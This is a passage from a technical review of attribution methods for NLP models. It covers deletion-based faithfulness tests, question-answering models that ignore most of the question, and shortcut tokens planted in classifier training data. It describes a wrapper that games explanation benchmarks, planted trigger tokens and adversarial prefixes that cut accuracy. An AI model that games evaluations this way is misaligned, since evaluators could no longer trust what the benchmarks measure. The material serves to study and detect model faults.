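| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leaving out one token | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either a rating or a genuine cue word is enough for an output of 1, removing the rating from a review that contains both doesn't change the output. The model still uses ratings, because a review with a rating and no genuine cue word also gets an output of 1. A developer who tests only the first review could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use ratings.

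Integrated gradients, Shapley values and the LIME fit flag the rating, which is useful for finding candidates to examine more closely. But they give the same scores for all three models, even though the models would output 1, 0.5 and 0 on a review with only a rating. The quickest way to tell which case applies is to run the model on the rating alone and on the review without it.

### Cost and access

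The table gives the approximate cost of scoring one text of n tokens.

| Method | Runs of the model | Access needed | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | How to reduce the vector |
| Integrated gradients | m forward and backward, often 20–300 | Weights | Baseline |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights, and a rule for every operation | Rules |
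| Leaving out one token | n + 1 forward | Output scores | Replacement for the token |
| LIME | N forward, often 1,000 or more | Output scores | Replacement, weights, N |
| Shapley value, exact | 2ⁿ forward | Output scores | Replacement |
| Shapley value, sampled orders | About n forward per order | Output scores | Replacement, number of orders |
| Probabilistic attribution | Up to one forward per vocabulary entry, for each token | Probabilities of prompt and response tokens | None |

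Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all of these methods. If a model runs only on its owner's servers, outsiders are mostly limited to hiding tokens, which still requires some kind of output score. If the service returns only text, they can estimate a score by asking for the label many times and counting the answers, but this multiplies the number of queries. Probabilistic attribution uses the probabilities of the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, which is more than most services provide. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

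## Checking scores by deleting tokens

Since nobody can directly observe which tokens a model used, researchers mostly check attribution scores by deleting tokens. If a method gives high scores to the tokens the model used, deleting those tokens should change the prediction a lot, and deleting others should change it little.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two widely used measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the set of top-scored tokens. Then

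comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good, but sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a low value means the top-scored tokens are almost enough to produce the prediction on their own.

The review "The plot drags and the lead actor looks bored. 4/10." has ten words, counting the rating as one. In this example, a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.96, and two attribution methods each pick out the two words they score highest. All the probabilities in the example are invented.

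| Top two words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4/10", "bored" | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| "drags", "bored" | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The first method does better on both measures, although most readers would find the second method's choice more plausible. In this case a developer would want the deletion test to give this result, because the first method's scores point to the rating.

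The result depends on how many tokens count as top-scored. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as people typically mark as evidence in the dataset, or average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also run the test on random scores for reference. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, they got these averages:

| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with words people marked |
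|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both deletion measures, while attention agreed best with people. On SNLI, attention did worse than random scores on sufficiency, at 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and don't claim that their measures are the best.

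### Texts with holes

The main objection to deleting tokens is that the resulting text is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the missing words. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be for images. A classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the input was replaced with an average value. New classifiers trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first classifier failed because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

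Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this argument is incomplete. They point out that for any one trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced some tokens. They object instead that the size of the change partly reflects accidents of training, when people expect scores to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a user then scores a word by replacing it with the mask token. The training data never contained a mask token, so the model's output for it depends on things like the random seed, and so does every score.

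How the tokens are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the texts were less strange to the model. Mask tokens did well, as did blocking all attention to the removed positions. With BERT on short film-review sentences, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over likely replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising because it is the only approach that keeps the text fluent. This result may reflect the measure more than the strangeness of the texts, since a fluent replacement can add sentiment of its own and mislead the classifier without looking strange.

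The difference between whole and damaged texts also makes the measures easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether tokens have been deleted from a text and changes the model's output only if they have. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, compared with 0.16 for LIME without the wrapper. The F1 score on whole texts stayed at 58.2. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it shows that a model's behaviour on damaged texts can be unrelated to its behaviour on the texts people care about.

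### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues' answer is to let the model get used to the holes. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works like this:

1. Score every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top-scored 10%, say, with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the changed data and measure their accuracy.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen parts, and repeat for larger percentages.

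If deleting the highest-scoring tokens lowers accuracy more than deleting random ones, those tokens were probably informative. If it doesn't, the scores may be bad, or the data may contain the same information twice.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second case with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A method may correctly give its top score to "great", but after the experimenters mask that word everywhere, a new model can learn to use "really liked it" and do just as well. The paper's recursive version of ROAR therefore computes new scores from the new model before masking the next batch of tokens, so the second round would find "liked".

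To score a method, Madsen and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of masked tokens, take the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the method, and divide it by the largest area possible. A method no better than chance gets 0%. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, integrated gradients got 35% on film reviews and plain gradients 25%. On a synthetic question-answering task, plain gradients got 34% and integrated gradients −28%, though with wide error bars. Scores also depended on the model. On SNLI, integrated gradients got 57% with RoBERTa and −14% with a recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single method can be recommended in general, and that users have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

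When a model is retrained on masked text, the masks can leak the label. If a method gives "bad" a high score in negative reviews, the experimenters mask it there, so any "bad" that is still visible signals a positive review. The new model can learn this, which may raise its accuracy and make a good method look worse than it is. Retraining can also make scores look better than they should. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) transformed image scores in ways that can't add any information about the model, and ROAR results often improved, apparently because the test favours blurry maps. It isn't clear how far this applies to text, where the rough equivalent of blurring would be to spread each score over neighbouring tokens.

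The biggest problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues admit this, and Madsen and colleagues describe their version as a test of an architecture on a task. This seems to make ROAR nearly useless for detecting reliance on spurious cues. For example, a sentiment classifier may rely on ratings, and an attribution method may correctly rank them first. ROAR masks the ratings and trains a new classifier, which learns from the prose instead, so accuracy barely changes and the correct method looks useless. The recursive version then masks the sentiment words too, and accuracy falls, but by then the scores come from a classifier trained without the ratings.

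### Training on masked texts from the start

Another solution is to train the model under study on texts with missing tokens, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing tokens no longer mattered much.

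Deletion results also changed a lot. On a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's scores fell from 52 points to 36. Hase and colleagues take such drops as evidence that strange inputs had inflated the earlier figures. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained on incomplete texts also learns to predict from whatever evidence remains, and this alone would reduce the effect of each deletion.

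In the same experiments, most attribution methods did worse than a simple search that tries random sets of tokens, runs the deletion test on each and keeps the best. LIME did worse on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, with about the same amount of computation. Only a more refined search that Hase and colleagues designed consistently did better than the random search. So someone who just wants a few tokens that are enough for the prediction can search for them directly. But there may be several such sets, and the search may not return the one with the spurious cue.

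Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training to any amount of masking. For half of each training batch, they drew a rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens. Because training hides tokens at random but the test hides those that a method ranks highest, they also checked statistically whether the model's internal vectors for the test texts looked like those for randomly masked texts. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, methods that hide tokens generally gave more faithful scores than methods that use gradients. This makes sense because the missing tokens had been a problem for computing the token-hiding methods' scores, as well as for testing them.

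The newest version builds masking into pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which learns to restore text when any share of its tokens is masked, from none to all. The model therefore already treats a mask as missing information. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

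Unlike ROAR, these approaches test the model that the developer will use. But the developer has to plan for them before training, and the training may change what the model relies on. A classifier that sees thousands of reviews with the rating masked has to learn to use the prose. That may be a good thing, but the results are then weak evidence about a classifier trained in the usual way.

### Scores that keep more of the text

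For decoders, some researchers avoid choosing a cut-off by using the scores themselves as probabilities. Each score sᵢ has to lie between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, they keep the embedding of token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise set it to zero. They then measure the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. With D₀ for the distance when all embeddings are zero,

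soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀.

Here a *high* value is good. Soft comprehensiveness is D/D₀ when each token instead disappears with probability sᵢ.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well here simply by giving high scores to everything. The larger its average score, the more words survive, and the less the output changes. They measured this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews:

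| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of eight methods. Value zeroing, which blanks out each token's representation in turn and records the effect, came last.

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.36 but keeps the order the same. With the same π, every method keeps the same number of tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

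This changed the ranking a lot. On film reviews, with both Llama and Mistral (another open model), random scores now came last of nine methods, and attention and value zeroing took the first two places. Grad-ELLM, which had been first, came third with one model and fifth with the other.

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. For each token and layer, it combines how well the token's key matches the current query with a gradient-based estimate of how much the token's value vector would raise the next token's logit. It sets negative results to zero and sums the rest across layers. On corrected comprehensiveness, it had the best average over five datasets with both models. One reason to discount this result a little is that Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures. Another is that, with one of the models, the yes/no question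 dataset dominates the average because its values were between 1.6 and 2.4, while those for the other four datasets stayed below 0.9. Without that dataset, value zeroing and attention would both score better than Grad-ELLM with that model.

Even after the correction, the attribution methods only outperformed random scores when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order. The second possibility would make the scores less useful for finding a single telltale token.

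### Comparing with random deletions

A raw comprehensiveness of 0.2 means little unless one knows what deleting arbitrary tokens would have done. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison for every text. They keep only the top-scored 20% of tokens and compute the share of the prediction that survives:

(s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)),

where s is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it gives 0.72, and with nothing 0.50, so the share is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. If the top-scored tokens do better than 46 of them, the win rate is 92%, and 50% would be chance.

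Every experiment also has two versions. One deletes the other tokens. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with spans of text from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label. This makes the text look more natural, but the replacements can still express some sentiment.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradient scores. In several reviews, an opening "a" had a higher gradient score than the adjectives. Deletion and infill, the two ways of removing tokens, could also lead to opposite conclusions. For attention in a small Llama model on inference pairs, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen on the same data, it was 77.3%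 with deletion and 77.5% with infill. Win rates tended to be higher with deletion on short texts and, for most models, with infill on long reviews.

The comparison with random sets is meant to cancel out the effect of strange inputs, since deleting random tokens makes the input strange too. The 44-point gap suggests that it doesn't fully work. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting a result more when they agree, which seems sensible. But a high win rate only shows that the scores are better than chance, and a method could achieve that while missing the most important token.

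They also checked whether scores that agree with people are more faithful. For three models on inference pairs, they correlated the win rate with the overlap between the top-scored words and the words people had marked as evidence. All correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. So agreement with people can't replace a faithfulness test, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued on conceptual grounds. But the result doesn't show that the models used the wrong words. One of the three, GPT-2, got only 31–34% of such pairs right in a separate test of prompts, which is about what guessing gives with three labels. There is no reason to expect a model that can't do the task to use the evidence people use.

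### What a deletion result shows about a spurious cue

A method can score well on a whole dataset and still miss a rare cue. Suppose 5% of reviews contain a rating, and finding it raises comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.41, as in the invented example above. A method that finds every rating would then average only 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019 higher across the dataset than one that misses them all. For comparison, attention and gradients differed by 0.013 on DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews.

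A good result for one text is more informative, but it applies to the deleted tokens as a group. If "drags", "bored" and "4/10" all have high scores and deleting them changes the label, the two words may be responsible and the rating irrelevant. To test the rating, the developer has to delete it alone. If the probability of "negative" then drops sharply, the prediction for this review depends on the rating, unless the drop comes from the gap left by the deletion. Changing the rating to "9/10" avoids the gap, but it also adds evidence for the other label.

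A small drop is much harder to interpret, because the honest evidence may be enough by itself, as in the min(1, a + b) model. Consider another invented classifier:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.96 |
| Without "4/10" | 0.95 |
| Without "drags" and "bored" | 0.95 |
| Only "4/10" | 0.95 |
| Only "drags" and "bored" | 0.95 |
| Without all three | 0.50 |

A method that highlights only the rating and one that highlights only the sentiment words both get a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.01, so deleting tokens gives no reason to prefer either. A developer who sees only the second method's scores would conclude that the model relies on the prose. But this classifier would probably call a positive review negative if it ended in "4/10" and the praise were mild enough. Only a developer who already suspects ratings would think to run the classifier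 on the rating alone. To test whether attribution scores can reveal a shortcut that a developer doesn't suspect, researchers usually plant one in the training data, so that they know which tokens should score highly.

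## Question-answering models that ignored most of the question

Planting a shortcut isn't the only way to test attribution scores. Researchers can also take a model whose faults nobody knows, guess at a fault from the scores, and check the guess by editing the inputs. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, did this with three question-answering models and found faults in all of them. This was an early success for attribution, but the models are now history. None of them was a pretrained Transformer:

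- The image model answered questions about photos. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processed the question, and the model then chose among the 3,000 commonest answers in its training data. Its accuracy was 61.1%.
- The table model, Neural Programmer, answered questions about Wikipedia tables by writing a program of four operations, such as picking the first row or printing a column. Its accuracy was 33.5%, which was state of the art for models trained only on final answers.
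- The reading-comprehension model, which combined convolution with self-attention, picked out the answer to a question in a passage.

### Scoring, guessing and editing

For the image model, the procedure had four steps:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the words of each question, with an empty question as the baseline and the image unchanged.
2. Count how often each word gets the top score in its question.
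3. Form a hypothesis about which words the model relies on and which it ignores.
4. Edit the questions to test the hypothesis, and measure what happens to the answers.

Because the baseline uses the same image, the scores divide up only what the question adds to the prediction from the image alone. Mudrakarta and colleagues left out examples where the top answer was the same with an empty question, since the scores are then uninformative. This removed the most extreme cases of the fault they were looking for. Simply running the image model with empty questions showed that it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, getting about 27% of the questions right.

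### One word and a few prefixes

The image model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few of these words had high attribution scores, so Mudrakarta and colleagues changed some of the low-scoring ones. The model still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

Over the whole validation set, the words that most often had the highest attribution scores were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", while informative nouns often scored very low. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the model used the generic words to determine the type of answer, then chose among the few answers of that type that it could give for the image.

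They first deleted all words from the questions except those that most often received the highest attribution scores. With only "color" left, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. But it also got 44.3% on empty questions, and any question without "color" becomes empty in this test, so most of the remaining accuracy did not depend on that word.

The second test is better evidence. Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases that add no content in front of every question. They built three from generic words with high attribution scores and three from words with low scores.

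| Prefix | Words in it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scored | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-scored | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scored | 31.7% |
| All three combined | High-scored | 19% |
| "tell me" | Low-scored | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low-scored | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low-scored | 49.8% |
| All three combined | Low-scored | 46.9% |

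In the combined rows, a question presumably counts as right only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes.

The low-scored prefixes serve as a control, because any unusual opening might confuse a model. They lower accuracy by 5 to 11 points each, while the high-scored prefixes lower it by 26 to 29. The comparison is slightly uneven because two of the controls are only two words long, but length alone can't explain the gap. Of the two four-word prefixes, "in not many words" reduces accuracy to 32.5% and "answer this for me" reduces it to 49.8%.

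Mudrakarta and colleagues also replaced the subject of each question with nouns that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" and "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This shows that the model often ignored the subject, but it is weaker evidence about whether the scores were right, because the experiment had no control with high-scoring nouns.

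### A table that happened to be sorted

For the table model, Mudrakarta and colleagues scored the question's words separately for each operation in the program. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" led the model to choose the operation "first". The answer was right only because the table listed countries in order of gold medals.

Row order is a spurious cue. People often sort tables by the column that others will ask about, so the right answer is often in the top row, but a model that understood the question would find the answer in any row. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the data with tables perturbed to test for reliance on row order.

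The model's programs also depended heavily on the table. About 37% of the operations it chose were the same ones it chose when the question was empty. For many tables with columns such as "gold", "silver" and "rank", the program it chose for an empty question left out the last row, presumably because medal tables usually end with a total. This can give a wrong answer if the table has no total. Mudrakarta and colleagues found this pattern by scoring the column names, and editing the questions alone would not have shown it.

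They again added phrases to the questions. The word "not" tended to trigger the operations "next", "last" and "min", and adding "in not a lot of words" to the end of each question cut accuracy to 10.0%. Adding "please answer", whose words had low scores, left it at 30.7%. Four phrases with trigger words together lowered accuracy to 3.3%, and two control phrases together lowered it to 27.1%. The first two trigger phrases alone lowered accuracy to 5.6%, so the difference was not only due to using more trigger phrases than control phrases.

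Even deleting words like "a", "at" and "the" lowered accuracy to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered "next", and the model answered wrongly when "at" was deleted. Many people leave such words out of search queries, so this fault could affect ordinary users.

### Predicting which distractors work

Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to predict how Jia and Liang's edits to passages would affect the reading-comprehension model. Each edit adds a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but doesn't change the right answer. Of 1,000 such edits, 508 fooled the model.

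The attribution scores suggested that an added sentence would be less likely to work if it lacked a noun or adjective from the question that the model relies on. As predicted, 63% of the additions without a high-scored word failed, compared with 40% of the rest. These figures imply that about 400 of the additions lacked such a word. Predicting failure for those and success for the others would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

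The scores helped a little, but part of the gain may have come from the fact that a sentence that keeps more of the question's words looks more like an answer, whichever words the model relies on. A comparison with additions that lacked a *low-scored* noun would have tested this.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also edited some failed additions by hand so that they caused wrong answers. For "Who was Count of Melfi", adding a sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not cause a wrong answer, but adding one about the mayor of Melfi did. In three of their five examples, however, they also moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, so a model's bias toward early sentences could have contributed to the result.

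### What the scores contributed

In all three cases, the edits rather than the attribution scores established that the model relied on the wrong things. If someone had thought of "in not many words" by chance, the fall in accuracy would have been just as good evidence of a fault. The scores reduced the number of phrases to try, and the controls suggest that they helped identify the right ones.

It is less clear whether this analysis required integrated gradients. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose the method because it was easy to implement and had an axiomatic justification. They didn't compare it with other methods. *How much should you ask?* (2018) used LIME on a different model and reached a similar conclusion for questions about passages. A few keywords were often enough, and in some cases the answer stayed correct after over 90% of the question's words were removed. But this result doesn't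 show which method would have found better prefixes.

A plain list of common words might also have worked. "What", "is" and "how" occur in many questions, so they have more chances to score highest, and counting top scores confuses how much a word matters with how often it appears. Agrawal and colleagues had already shown, without using attribution, that visual question-answering models often reach their final answer after processing only a small part of the question.

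*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) repeated the procedure for questions that blind people had asked about their photos, and looked at each word's average score as well as its total. "What", "many", "is", "this" and "how" again scored high. In one example, adding "in not many words" to a question about the colour of a fruit changed the answer to "1", which fits the idea that "many" leads the model to answer with a number. The prefix with the largest effect lowered the Pythia model's accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it got with empty questions.

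This is weaker evidence for the scores than the original study's, because Halbe computed them on a model other than Pythia and included no low-scored phrases as controls. In Halbe's test, "answer this for me", a control in the 2018 study, lowered Pythia's accuracy by almost 7 points. Pythia wasn't a Transformer either.

### The same tests on Transformers

Most later studies of Transformers either compute attribution scores or edit the questions, but not both.

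Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, show that attribution scores can be misleading on their own. They computed integrated gradients for passage words at each layer of BERT. For "how many" and "how much" questions, the five top-scored words included 5.6% of the numbers in the passage at the first layer and 15.5% at the last. In one passage, "four" and "second" scored high although the answer was "eight". BERT answered 87% of the "how many" and "how much" questions exactly right, but a developer who saw only the scores might conclude that it confuses numbers.

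In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on five datasets and then changed the test questions. On questions from Google searches, its F1 score was 73.5 with the full question, 50.3 with only the first word, and 32.7 with no question at all. So BERT, too, could answer many questions after seeing very little of them. Adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" lowered its F1 score by only 2 to 6 points across the datasets, but the researchers hadn't chosen these words by attribution, so the words resemble the 2018 controls more than the harmful prefixes.

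The negation test also revealed an annotation artifact. Four of the five models mostly gave the same answer to "Who was" and "Who wasn't" questions. The fifth, which almost never did, was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some questions the passages don't answer. In its training data, 85% of the questions with "n't" had no answer, so the model had probably learned to give no answer when it saw "n't" rather than to understand negation. A high attribution score on "n't" would look reasonable to a person, so it would not reveal this shortcut.

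*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) searched for replacement words or names in a question that made a large BERT model give the same answer with a higher probability. One passage said that the Spanish had renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When the edited question asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to, the model still answered "San Mateo", and its probability rose from 98% to 99%. A small search for replacement words succeeded on over 60% of the questions, and a larger one on up to 95%. Searching for names succeeded less often, but still on more than half of the questions. Only about half of the successful word replacements gave a well-formed question that needed a different answer, compared with 84% for names. Training on such altered questions made the model much less vulnerable.

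*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) used several attribution methods on RoBERTa and compared their scores with how the model answered when the input was edited. One question asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, which suggests that the model compared them. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both to "romance", the model still answered "yes".

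They did this for 50 yes/no questions and tried to predict from the scores whether the edits would change the answer. For 276 other questions, they predicted whether the model would resist every added sentence of the type Jia and Liang used.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner outcome | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence | 64.0% | 58.3% |
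| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| Best method that scores pairs of tokens | 84.0% | 70.0% |

The scores contain information about the model, but anyone who relied on them without also editing the inputs would often be wrong. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's cut-off to maximize accuracy on the same examples. For added sentences, integrated gradients roughly matched the 61% implied by the 2018 figures. Scoring pairs of tokens probably worked better because answering these questions involves comparing words.

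The counting step may be less reliable for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients mixes the baseline and input in ways so unlike real text that function words such as "and" often get the highest scores partway along the path. In 2018, high scores on generic words suggested a fault in the model, which the prefixes confirmed, but in a large language model the same pattern might come from the attribution method.

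*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer by Llama, Qwen or Mistral helped a second language model predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the top-scored token changed the share of predictions that exactly matched by about a point or less, while naming the top-scored sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. This is weak evidence about spurious cues, since a word that mattered for one question may be irrelevant to the next, but it suggests that single tokens poorly summarize how these models use a passage.

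Newer table systems seem to rely less on row order. In *FREB-TQA* (2024), moving rows lowered the accuracy of six of them, including GPT-3.5, by at most about 5 points on one dataset, although the questions differed from those used in 2018.

Models still miss small changes of meaning. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems and gave them to leading models of that year. When the researchers deleted most of the description, the models' programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, largely because the function's name identified the problem. With a neutral name, the median pass rate was 65%. When the researchers swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. Some of those may have failed because they were faulty, so the share that adapted correctly could be lower.

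Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed one logical operator in a puzzle so that the right answer changed too. Seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters gave the old answer in 16–42% of cases on one dataset and 3–24% on another. Some of these may be ordinary reasoning errors that happened to match the old answer. The models in both studies are older or much smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those. Both studies show that the weakness survived in Transformers, but neither computed attribution scores, so they don't show whether the scores would have revealed it.

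## Shortcuts planted in sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Researchers can find a fault in an existing model by editing its inputs, but they still don't know exactly which tokens should have scored highest. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data, checked that the models had learned them, and measured how often each attribution method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

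### The protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it, such as "zeroa" and "onea", that never occur in the original data.
2. Sample texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random places, and let the tokens determine the label, whatever the text says. Add these synthetic examples to the original training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
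4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Compute attribution scores for new texts that all contain the shortcut, and see how high the planted tokens rank.

Because the tokens are invented, the original data can't contain counterexamples to the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues planted three types:

- Single token: "zeroa" means label 0 and "onea" means label 1.
- Token in context: "zeroa" and "onea" have these meanings only if a third invented token also appears in the text.
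- Ordered pair: if both tokens appear, the label is 0 when "zeroa" comes first and 1 when "onea" does. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0.

For the ordered pair, they also added just one of the tokens to some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicts the label by itself.

They planted each shortcut in three datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, with an average length of 20 tokens, and IMDB contains full reviews about ten times as long. The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. A single phrase can make a comment toxic, while a film review's label depends on its overall sentiment.

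Two checks tested whether a model used the shortcut. The model trained on mixed data had to score close to 100% on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, and the model trained on the original data had to score about 50%. BERT models trained on mixed data averaged 99.91% across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with a minimum of 99.7%. The planted tokens set the labels independently of the rest of the text, so a model can't reach that accuracy without using them.

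The models should also do well on ordinary texts. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that developers don't need explanations to find a bug that causes wrong predictions, because ordinary accuracy figures already show it.

In some synthetic texts, the other words support the same label as the shortcut, so a model could be using both. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

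### Precision at k and mean rank

Let k be the number of tokens in the shortcut, which is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the other types. Precision at k is the share of the k top-scored tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over all texts. Mean rank is the average number of top-scored tokens needed to include every shortcut token. The best possible values are 1 for precision and k for mean rank.

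Suppose that three methods rank the words of the example sentence like this:

| Ranking, highest score first | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| onea, zeroa, fun, charming, movie, and, a | 1 | 2 |
| zeroa, charming, onea, fun, movie, and, a | 0.5 | 3 |
| zeroa, charming, fun, movie, and, a, onea | 0.5 | 7 |

The last two rankings have the same precision, but a developer would probably notice "onea" in the second and miss it in the third. A developer who sees only "zeroa", half of the shortcut, might test it alone, find that it has no effect, and mistakenly conclude that the scores were wrong.

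### Results for BERT

Each cell gives the precision for SST2 sentences, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order. The scores explain logits. LIME hides words by replacing them with the unknown-word token.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
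| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
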